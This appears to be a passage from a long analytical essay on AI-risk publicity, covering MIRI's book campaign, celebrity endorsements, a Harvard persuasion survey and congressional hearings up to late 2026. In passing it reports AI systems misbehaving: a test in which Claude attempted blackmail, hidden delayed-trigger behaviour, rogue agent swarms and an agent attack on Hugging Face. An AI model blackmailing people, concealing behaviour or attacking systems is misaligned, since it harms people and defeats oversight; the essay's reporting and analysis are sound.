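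ControlAI's experience only partly supports another common reply, that money can't guarantee viewers. ControlAI paid to make videos for its own YouTube channel, but all those from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views between them when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on it in April 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber who already had an audience got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many.

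Viewing time per dollar spent on AI safety videos also varies a lot. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises about 120 minutes per dollar. The AI in Context video about AI 2027 got about 525 minutes per dollar, and the channel's MechaHitler video got 144.

### How much airtime sceptics get

Sceptics also get long interviews, at least on specialist shows. A week after his conversation with Aschenbrenner, Patel interviewed François Chollet, an AI researcher who argued that language models alone wouldn't lead to AGI. In April 2025, two weeks after the AI 2027 episode, he interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought AGI was probably decades away.

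Some people doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe without doubting that it will advance quickly, and a host can include one kind of sceptic while neglecting the other. Weiss-Blatt mainly disputes the claims about extinction, but she also rejects the idea that equal time is fair. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) criticises a documentary for treating the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will kill everyone, as comparable experts.

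If shows divided airtime according to expert opinion instead, the split would depend on the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Yet in the survey of thousands of AI researchers, at least 38% gave a 10% chance or more to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Someone can hold both views, because a 10% chance of catastrophe at some point does not mean the danger is imminent. By this standard, a show should book mostly sceptics if it asks whether AI is about to kill us, but not if it asks whether AI could ever do so.

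Even if sceptics got as many hours as people who predict dramatic scenarios, they wouldn't draw the same audience. Spartz has moved from covering the AI industry's developments to telling stories about how superhuman AI could take over, because he thinks stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Video makers have much less to film when a sceptic expects the next ten years to be fairly ordinary.

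## Bestsellers and celebrity endorsements since 2014

Many podcast guests have a book to promote, and publishers promote books partly with praise from well-known people. An *endorsement* is a public recommendation of a text, or a signature under it, by someone other than its authors. It can have three effects:

1. More people hear of the argument.
2. More people believe it.
3. The argument becomes more respectable, so people who already believed it are willing to say so.

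An endorsement can have one of these effects without the others. A pop star who links to an essay on AI risk may bring it a million views without persuading anyone. A retired general who praises it may bring it few readers but make it easier for a congressional aide to mention at work.

An endorsement is evidence for a claim only if the endorser is better placed than the reader to judge it. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, knows far more about the technology than most readers. An actor may be a good judge of whether a book is readable but has no such expertise in AI. Many scientists are closer to the actor than to Hinton, because a physicist or geneticist may never have worked on AI.

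### From "Superintelligence" to the letters of 2023

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, published *Superintelligence*, a book about how hard it would be to control AI far cleverer than its makers. A few weeks later Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and said AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, but both were famous, and the book became a bestseller despite being dense.

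In January 2015 Musk and Hawking signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it. The signatories asked mainly for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, which hardly anyone in the field would oppose. Musk also gave the institute $10 million for such research.

In a much more demanding letter in March 2023, the institute called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 30,000 others signed it. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

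Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These people understood the technology, and the company heads were admitting that their own products might be dangerous, although critics regard such warnings as marketing. Headline writers also had less to cut from one sentence than from a 20,000-word essay.

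### The campaign for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, spent about two decades mainly on technical research but now concentrates on warning people about superintelligence. Its biggest effort so far is a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published on 16 September 2025.

The campaign began in May, when Bensinger invited people to order copies four months early in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*. Soares (2025) explained in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that preorders count towards first-week sales, which determine a book's place on the bestseller list. Early orders also affect how many copies the publisher prints, and shops promote a book more if they have plenty in stock. The publisher had told him that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of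 making the list and that 20,000 would be "a big deal". He warned supporters that bulk orders don't count.

Soares also asked readers with famous friends to help him get endorsements by 30 May, in time to print them on the book. MIRI then arranged podcasts and interviews for the weeks around publication.

The plan also included advertisements, and one of the people choosing them explained to supporters why the ads should leave out dates. He said MIRI was much surer of what superintelligence would do than of when it would arrive, and people who saw one claim fail might reject the rest. He had noticed that many people took AI 2027 for a firm prediction about that year. MIRI seems to have advertised in the Washington Metro, since The Nation (2026) quoted someone who wanted more weapons advertisements there and fewer for "some dumb book like If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies".

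*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* entered the New York Times bestseller list at number 7 for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The New Yorker and the Guardian included it among their best books of the year, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books.

Judging by Soares's figures, about 10,000 copies may have been enough for a place on the list. The interviews reached far more people. MIRI (2025) reported millions of views for the authors' appearances, which included the Ezra Klein and Sam Harris podcasts and an interview with Hank Green. Producing and promoting the book cost much more than it earned. For MIRI, the book was partly a way to get interviews, because a new book with an alarming title attracts coverage that two researchers' worries about AI would not.

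MIRI's December fundraiser, its first in six years, is a rough indication of how much the publicity helped the organisation itself. It raised just over $1.8 million, which even with $1.6 million in matching funds was well short of the $6 million target. Viewers may have acted in other ways, such as writing to a legislator.

### What the praise on the cover is worth

By the summer, an unusual mix of people had praised the book. *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bourgon, 2025) listed the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. It also listed entertainers, including Stephen Fry, Mark Ruffalo and the musician Grimes.

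Fry's blurb for Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* praises its use of analogy and parable to explain AI to general readers. As a writer and broadcaster, he is well qualified to judge that. Bernanke's endorsement suggests that the authors aren't cranks, but his expertise is in banking crises, and he has no special knowledge of whether AI would kill everyone.

Bernanke's endorsement also came partly by chance. A supporter of the book plays board games online every week with the son of a prominent economist. He got this friend an advance copy and thinks the friend recommended it to Bernanke. The supporter also guessed that the book would have received roughly the same praise in 2021. If he is right, the endorsements came because someone finally asked for them, and eminent people's opinions may not have changed much since then.

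Readers of Bourgon's post argued about how much the praise proves. One considered blurbs weaker evidence than job references. A job applicant can choose from only a few former managers, who know his work, whereas a publicist can approach any number of famous people who know little about the subject. If one prominent person in ten would praise any well-written book, sending it to 100 of them would produce about ten blurbs, whatever the merits of its argument.

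A member of the book's team replied that the team hadn't sent out many copies, that most went to people whose views on AI it didn't know, and that few of the responses were negative. But some people never replied, and they may have disliked the book. The team could settle much of this by publishing how many copies it sent and how many refusals it received.

People may endorse a book or statement without accepting its main claim. Schneier signed the 2023 statement on extinction and wrote two days later that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He compared the risk to those of pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought deserved serious attention but not panic. In 2025 he praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Perhaps he had changed his mind by then, or perhaps he thought people should read the book even if he disagreed with it.

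Endorsements make a book respectable largely regardless of whether the endorsers are right. Several readers thought that people who see such an extreme title first wonder whether the authors are crazy, and that praise from a general or a Nobel-winning economist quickly reassures them. Officials still felt that praising the book openly was risky. Bourgon wrote that many members of Congress, government officials and their staff declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

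### What reviewers thought of the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, a superintelligence could develop drives that nobody intended and would kill everyone in pursuing them. They are nearly certain that this would happen if anyone built one, and they conclude that governments should stop anyone from doing so.

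According to MIRI, journalists either called the book a must-read or dismissed it. Clara Collier, reviewing it in Asterisk magazine, found it more accessible and up to date than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent. A critic of MIRI quoted her review under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*.

Some people who worry about AI also objected before publication. One reader of Soares's announcement repeated a point that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made in 2022. Yudkowsky and others often compare AI training to natural selection, which shaped humans without making it their goal to spread their genes. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers can deliberately select for the behaviour they want. If people carefully bred humans to be friendly and obedient, he thought, it would probably work until the bred humans' abilities far exceeded those of people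 today. A defender of the book replied that a creature's behaviour can change once it leaves the environment that shaped it.

The reader wanted the book to answer such objections because experts' support would help win a treaty. Soares replied that most of his test readers had known nothing about the subject and that answers to informed sceptics would go online. That makes sense if the aim is to reach the public, but a general reader who finishes the book convinced may not have seen the best objections to it.

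Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes this choice as part of a wider dispute about tactics. Moderates believe that cautious language keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI believes that the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a blunt one. Scott Alexander noted that both sides would hold their views anyway, but that each also thinks its own message is better publicity.

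### Royals, scientists and YouTubers

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published its shortest demand yet. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities backed the statement at its launch, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* (2025). Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* listed Trump's allies Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside the Pope's adviser on AI and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among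 the backers.

The celebrities who signed the statement got most of the headlines. The Associated Press headline, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), named no AI researcher. In Fiji, FBC News ran *Prince Harry joins call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) under "Entertainment". Readers of that page may never have opened an article about AI policy, so the prince gave the statement a new audience. But someone who saw only the headline would not have learned that Hinton had also signed.

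The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day, as Future of Life Institute (2025) reported, and 71,390 by late July 2026.

| Date | What signatories supported | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research on safe and beneficial AI | More than 8,000 |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | More than 30,000 |
| May 2023 | Treating extinction risk as a global priority | Hundreds |
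| October 2025 | A conditional ban on superintelligence | 71,390 by July 2026 |

The signature counts are a poor measure of support because the May 2023 statement collected names from researchers and leaders, while anyone could sign the 2025 statement. The demands became stronger over the decade, but the 2025 statement does not specify how scientists would show that they agree or who would measure public support.

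Other groups have since adopted the same demand. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 contains it almost word for word, according to the copy on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. The organisations on the declaration's front page include a teachers' union, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. An actors' union has more practical reasons than extinction to worry about AI, and the declaration also covers jobs, families and the concentration of power.

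The largest celebrity campaign by follower count, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, began on 3 October 2026. It calls for a global slowdown and advertises support from YouTubers with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, has 83 million of them. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) warned that the total counts subscriptions rather than people, and that subscribers don't necessarily agree with the petition. The YouTubers weren't paid to sign, although the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos about AI risk.

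The signatories' reasons vary a lot. One mentioned the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, another signed to protect the environment, and a third to fight AI-generated misinformation. A broad statement attracts people who disagree about the danger, so a long list of names shows support for the demand but not for any particular argument.

### A documentary in 786 cinemas

Film-makers have also tried to reach a mass audience. On 27 March 2026, Focus Features released *The AI Doc*, the documentary that Weiss-Blatt accused of false balance. Its producers had worked on the Oscar-winning films *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and *Navalny*.

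The documentary *The AI Doc* earned $646,020 in its first weekend and $1.27 million in two weeks, according to The Numbers (2026). *Project Hail Mary*, the top film that weekend, earned $54.5 million, according to mxdwn, which is about 84 times the documentary's opening. At an assumed $12 a ticket, the documentary sold about 106,000 tickets in American cinemas in those two weeks, and the average cinema had fewer than 70 customers for it over the opening weekend.

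The documentary had Oscar-winning producers and a wide release, but it did not draw a large cinema audience. If everyone stayed for all 104 minutes, cinemagoers watched about 184,000 hours in total. People watched the 80,000 Hours video about AI 2027 for 1.4 million hours, more than seven times as long, though that video was free and the viewing was spread over many months. The cinema figures exclude people who watched the documentary at home after its video release in April.

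### What changed at Harvard

The survey at Soares's Harvard talk is one of the few attempts to measure whether the book's argument changes minds. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people heard him speak for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked people to estimate the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges.

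The median answer among the 89 matched respondents moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, reported as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was. The median is the 45th answer in order, so it jumps 20 points as soon as that answer falls into the next range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

| Knew about the subject beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
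|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The fall among experts comes from two people. They may have found Kestin's counterarguments persuasive, but they could also have changed their answers for no particular reason. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

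The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of thinking about the question for an hour. People who have just heard a speaker warn about extinction may also feel expected to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. The second survey took place right after the event, and some of the change may have faded within weeks. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the result.

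Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, including them lowers the mean rise from 6.4 points to about 4.4.

Before Soares spoke, this audience's answer was about 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey. The wording differed, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend a talk with this title. That self-selection affected the audience's answers far more than the talk did.

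### Polls taken around the campaigns

In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with its wording, and 70% did. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. A comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites a poll published around the time of the 2025 statement, in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Team Human cites a September 2026 poll by the progressive group Data for Progress in which 68% supported pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence.

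Different groups commissioned these polls, and the questions differed, so the similar percentages don't establish that opinion was stable. None of the polls included a question about whether people had heard of the book or seen a celebrity's post. Most voters polled already agreed with the extinction statement two years before the book came out, so endorsements had little room to increase that kind of agreement.

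Agreeing with a sentence in a survey is easy, though, and extinction still came last when the Seismic Foundation asked people to rank their concerns about AI. A supporter of the book described the same problem in conversation, where people listen to the argument, call it interesting and then talk about the weather. Another supporter thought this was sensible, because people constantly hear wild claims they can't check and wait until others around them take one seriously before they act on it.

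### Can celebrities supply what was missing?

Research on celebrity endorsement outside AI has produced mixed results. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore used local sales of Oprah Winfrey's magazine and book-club choices to estimate that her support gained Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primary. But Johannes Knoll and Jörg Matthes combined 46 studies of celebrity endorsements in 2017 and found an average effect on attitudes of about zero, though endorsements worked better when the celebrity suited the product. Both findings concern much simpler choices than whether to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone.

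The obvious objection to celebrity campaigns is that fame isn't evidence. Prince Harry's signature has no bearing on whether AI systems will develop hostile goals, and people who defer to him could as easily defer to a celebrity who is wrong. Campaigners can reply that they already had evidence and expert support but lacked an audience. That is a fairly strong defence of appeals to the general public, most of whom will never read a technical paper whoever recommends it. It is a weak defence of appeals to informed sceptics such as Christiano, who already know the argument and want their objections answered.

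The reply also treats attention as harmless. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. This doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and the book calls for an international agreement, not violence. But a campaign that reaches millions will reach some unstable people.

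The famous names may have helped most by lending respectability, since officials were praising the book in private but keeping quiet in public. MIRI reported in December 2025 that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive and that several members of Congress had told it the book affected their thinking. However, politicians are often polite to authors, and AI itself had become harder to ignore. Campaigners now also use the names as a political argument. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti pointed to Bannon, Rice and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as signs of momentum behind a ban. None of the three is an expert on AI, but the list shows officials that people in both parties have already taken the position, which may make it safer to take.

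## Scenarios in hearings, speeches and officials' remarks

When a politician mentions an AI scenario, it may be small talk or the reason for a new law. It helps to separate four grades of uptake:

| Grade | What the official does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Mentions the text or its author | A recording or transcript |
| Borrowing the picture | Uses its images, phrases or plot, with or without credit | A close match with the text and no likelier source |
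| Using it as a reason | Cites it in support of a position | The official's own argument |
| Deciding because of it | Does something they would not have done otherwise | Evidence of what they would have done without it |

Whether an official cites a text does not show whether it influenced their decision. Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how governments use research, explained why in a 1979 article on the many meanings of "use". Sometimes a study settles a decision, and sometimes an official who has already decided cites whatever supports the choice. In other cases, ideas from research gradually shape an official's thinking over years, until nobody remembers where they came from. Weiss thought this gradual influence was much more common than a study settling a decision. Many officials she interviewed felt that research had influenced them but struggled to name a particular study.

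### What JD Vance said

Vice President JD Vance is probably the most senior official known to have read AI 2027. He mentioned it in Rome in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). The interview was released on 21 May 2025, six days after Douthat published his conversation with Kokotajlo. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance told him (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2025, *AI #117*), adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that the paper would have given him the gist, then moved on, so Vance didn't say what he thought of it.

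The rest of the interview suggests that Vance disagreed with much of AI 2027. AI 2027 describes AI overtaking humans at almost everything within a year or so, but Vance expected "a relatively slow pace of change". He compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left America with more bank tellers than before. He spoke at length about teenagers who might prefer chatbots to dating. He also worried that AI could make bank accounts unsafe and disrupt communications in space, but he could have got those worries from many sources other than AI 2027.

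Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether China would pause too, and feared that if it didn't, Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He also hoped Pope Leo would provide moral leadership on AI, which he thought the American government wasn't equipped to provide.

People who follow AI safety disagreed about what this meant. One critic of AI 2027 thought the scenario had failed because its most powerful reader came away worried about losing to China. The critic blamed the techno-thriller plot, in which the arms race overshadows the safety problem. Others were delighted that a vice president would even consider a pause, since Washington's default answer on new technology had been to beat China for a decade. Mowshowitz thought Vance was open to a pause if China joined,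 which was better than Mowshowitz had expected.

The critic compared Vance's answer with what a safety campaigner would have wanted to hear, while the others compared it with what Vance might have said if he had never read the scenario. Judging the scenario's influence requires the second comparison, but nobody knows what he would have said. Douthat had already raised the arms race in his question, so Vance's mention of China isn't good evidence that he was thinking of AI 2027.

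Vance's remark only named a text, which commits a politician to very little. A year later he praised the Pope's encyclical on AI to NBC News, saying "What I read of it sounds very profound", according to Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet, JD Vance Ponders*. In June 2026, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* still found it unclear how his thinking might translate into policy.

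### "The Matrix" in a committee room

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which deals with competition with China, held a 100-minute hearing on AI. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix*. He said it showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army" that had broken free of human control, and he called this a form of artificial general intelligence. Although the machines in the film don't belong to any country, he used them as a reason to worry about China, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate that technology.

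He then announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require such systems to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans. He wanted neither American nor Chinese AI released until people knew it was safe. He was already working on the bill when he played the clip, and he used the clip to make colleagues care about it.

Nobody at the hearing named AI 2027 or "Situational Awareness" aloud, though the witnesses' written statements may cite more. Some of the members' questions would fit either text. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about AI that does its own research and development, which drives the plot of AI 2027. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI that everyone would then have to contend with. But researchers had discussed both ideas for years, so these questions are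 weak evidence that either member had read a scenario.

The image of "a country of geniuses in a data center" is much easier to trace. It comes from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. His colleague Jack Clark told the committee to imagine such a country, without mentioning the essay. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI, borrowed the image from Clark and described the geniuses inventing ballistic missiles. A committee member who repeated it afterwards might have credited Beall or Clark, and a search of the transcript for the essay's title would have found nothing.

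Claims also lost their qualifications during the hearing, much as scenarios do in headlines:

- Clark first said that AI this powerful "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Later he said that Anthropic expected transformative technology to arrive at the end of 2026. By the end he was summarising his own forecast as "powerful AI arrives".
- Krishnamoorthi quoted a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Beall, citing him minutes later, had the architects of AI "purchasing remote bunkers".
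- Tokuda mentioned a possible loss of 10 to 20% of white-collar jobs and credited it to a colleague, Shontel Brown, who hadn't given any figure. The numbers match Amodei's warning about unemployment across the whole economy.

Clark, a co-founder of a leading AI company, told the committee in person that superhuman AI might be about 18 months away. His dates were at least as early as the one in AI 2027's title, so the committee didn't need a scenario to hear such a short timeline.

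The speakers named several sober sources. Beall cited an estimate by two research institutes that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips to China in a year. When the chairman, John Moolenaar, asked about his bill to track such chips, Beall repeated the figure as a reason to support it. Neal Dunn, a Republican, had read in Clark's newsletter about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and he asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn against him. Clark told him not to, because the companies publish this kind of research. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could act one way for six months and then another. Clark said that developers can hide such behaviour in a system and that it is very hard to find, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

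The blackmail experiment had a plot and a villain, like a scenario, but it actually happened, if only in an artificial test. That may make it ideal for politicians, who can retell it as easily as fiction without anyone objecting that it was made up. Clark later used it to explain why AI research shouldn't be automated carelessly, since nobody would want a system that occasionally resorts to blackmail to design its successor.

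The only AI book anyone named was Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*. Beall had seen it on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during a televised New Year's speech in 2018 and took it as a very clear sign that China's leaders were serious about AI. A book on a shelf is even weaker evidence of uptake than a mention, although Xi's staff may have put it there for people like Beall to notice.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members' grasp of the subject would have been "unthinkable just months ago", but noted that Washington had seemed to wake up once before, in spring 2023.

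### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his five-minute statement, he said he used to forecast AI's future at OpenAI and now runs a research nonprofit. He didn't mention AI 2027, but he described a similar future in which companies would automate AI research. Humans would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on AI-written explanations to understand what was going on.

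He made two requests:

1. The government should require far more transparency from AI companies. He said that several swarms of agents had gone rogue, but OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident, with six days on its premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park while being forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.
2. Companies should use less of their computing power to develop better AI. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend about half of it on this, and suggested 10% as an example.

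The second request would cut the computing power for research other than safety research to a fifth of its current level. Everything else, including safety research and serving customers, would have 1.8 times as much as it has now. Kokotajlo also said that if companies were really slowing down, their progress towards automating research should visibly slow.

The subcommittee's chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed that companies pay for damage caused by AI agents they had designed recklessly, and that users pay if they deployed agents recklessly. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he wanted to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". He had set out his proposal in a newspaper article the day before Kokotajlo testified, so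 he can't have got it from that testimony.

Several lawmakers supported more public reporting of AI incidents, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Kokotajlo's first request was similar, but Chris Painter, the president of METR, had also asked for such reporting. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Kokotajlo was probably invited partly because AI 2027 had made him famous. If so, the scenario helped him become a witness without anyone needing to discuss it at the hearing. But a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company would be an attractive witness anyway. Five days later he testified to the New York City Council alongside Jacob Coxon, who had not written a famous scenario but had recently and very publicly resigned from Anthropic.

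Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, then tried to get a sober forecast from representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They were testifying under oath, three of them only after the council had threatened subpoenas. Menin concluded that none of them could quantify the risk of a cataclysm, and called their answers "troubling at best". When developers can't give a probability, officials who want one may have to rely on critics' estimates.

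### The same future, opposite policies

The speakers at the June 2025 hearing mostly agreed that AI would become extremely powerful and that China was a rival. They wanted quite different things:

| Speaker | Picture of the future | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi | Machines escape human control | No release of AGI until it is safe |
| Beall | Humanity races against time as superintelligence approaches | Secret government tests for loss of control, and narrow talks with China |
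| Seth Moulton (Democrat) | Adversaries use AI without moral limits | An agreement like the Geneva Conventions |
| Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | The first country with superintelligence rules the century | The urgency of the Manhattan Project, and more clean energy |
| Thomas Mahnken (defence analyst) | A frightened America slows down and China overtakes it | Keep moving, and stop China from taking American technology |

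Torres went from superintelligence to tax credits for solar power within a couple of minutes. He argued that AI would need enormous amounts of electricity, that solar was the quickest source to build and that a bill before Congress would all but repeal the credits. Many Democrats supported those credits before anyone in Congress talked about superintelligence. His use of superintelligence looks like Weiss's second kind, in which someone finds a new argument for a position they already hold.

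People can also disagree about policy because they disagree about one fact. Suppose an official accepts AI 2027's account of the danger and puts the chance of losing control of AI at 30% if anyone races to build it, but only 10% if both countries slow down. She assumes that America will stay ahead if it races. If America pauses alone, China will carry on and win the race, with the same 30% chance of losing control. Everything then depends on how likely China is to carry on:

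| If America pauses | Chance of losing control | Chance that China dominates with AI it controls |
|---|---|---|
| China carries on with 80% probability | 26% | 56% |
| China carries on with 20% probability | 14% | 14% |
| (If America races instead) | 30% | 0% |

In the first case, a pause reduces the chance of losing control by only four percentage points and raises the chance of Chinese dominance by 56. It makes sense only if she thinks losing control would be at least 14 times as bad as Chinese dominance. In the second, a pause reduces the chance of losing control by more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance, so she should favour it even if she considers the two equally bad. She could believe everything in AI 2027 about dangerous AI and still not know which policy to support.

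Vance's question about whether China would pause is therefore sensible. Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. That is doubtful, since the research group Concordia AI publishes reports on the state of AI safety in China. But people can discuss the risks of AI and still keep developing it, as Americans have.

A speaker on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* accuses both AI 2027 and "Situational Awareness" of helping to create the race they describe. If officials in each country read that the other will never stop racing, they have less reason to offer to stop. This could happen, but showing that it has would require evidence of what officials in both countries read and how it changed their expectations.

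When Menin asked about the race with China, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, replied that America might be racing to build its own adversary, because AI with the wrong goals would be "everyone's adversary". Like Kokotajlo's scenario, his answer includes both a race and an AI that nobody controls, and listeners can still differ over which one to fear.

### What else was happening

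The policies that came soonest after AI 2027 owed little to it. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan called *Winning the Race*. Trump had ordered the plan in January, before AI 2027 came out, although its title would suit a reader who took from the scenario only that China must not win.

Less than a week after the House hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer had already reported opposition from several Republican senators and from Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas. Governors have many reasons unrelated to superintelligence to defend their states' powers.

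In May 2026 the White House indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI after David Sacks and others intervened, according to *AI #170*, a later issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. Illinois went ahead with a law that requires outside audits of AI companies. Illinois legislators had adapted it from laws in California and New York, and a New York legislator had introduced that state's bill a month before AI 2027 appeared.

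Congress became much more active on AI in September 2026, 17 months after the scenario's publication but only two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The week Coxon resigned, Hawley opened an investigation into the attack, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Scripps News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* that Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Sanders argued that AI companies' own leaders admitted they didn't fully understand the technology. By 15 September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

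The attack also dominated the hearing where Kokotajlo testified. The subcommittee had titled the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", and an advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the attack the day before, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Sam Altman declined an invitation to appear.

The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that governments act when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the political mood is right, all at the same time. A disaster can briefly bring these conditions together, opening what he called a policy window. Advocates who already have a proposal can then push it through, often after years of speeches and papers have got people used to the idea.

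The summer's security incidents best explain when Congress acted, because they came shortly before the burst of activity and politicians cited them. A scenario could still have shaped how some politicians interpreted the incidents. A senator who had read about AI systems with goals of their own might have seen the Hugging Face attack as an early warning of something much worse, while one who hadn't might have seen an ordinary hack by a badly made product.

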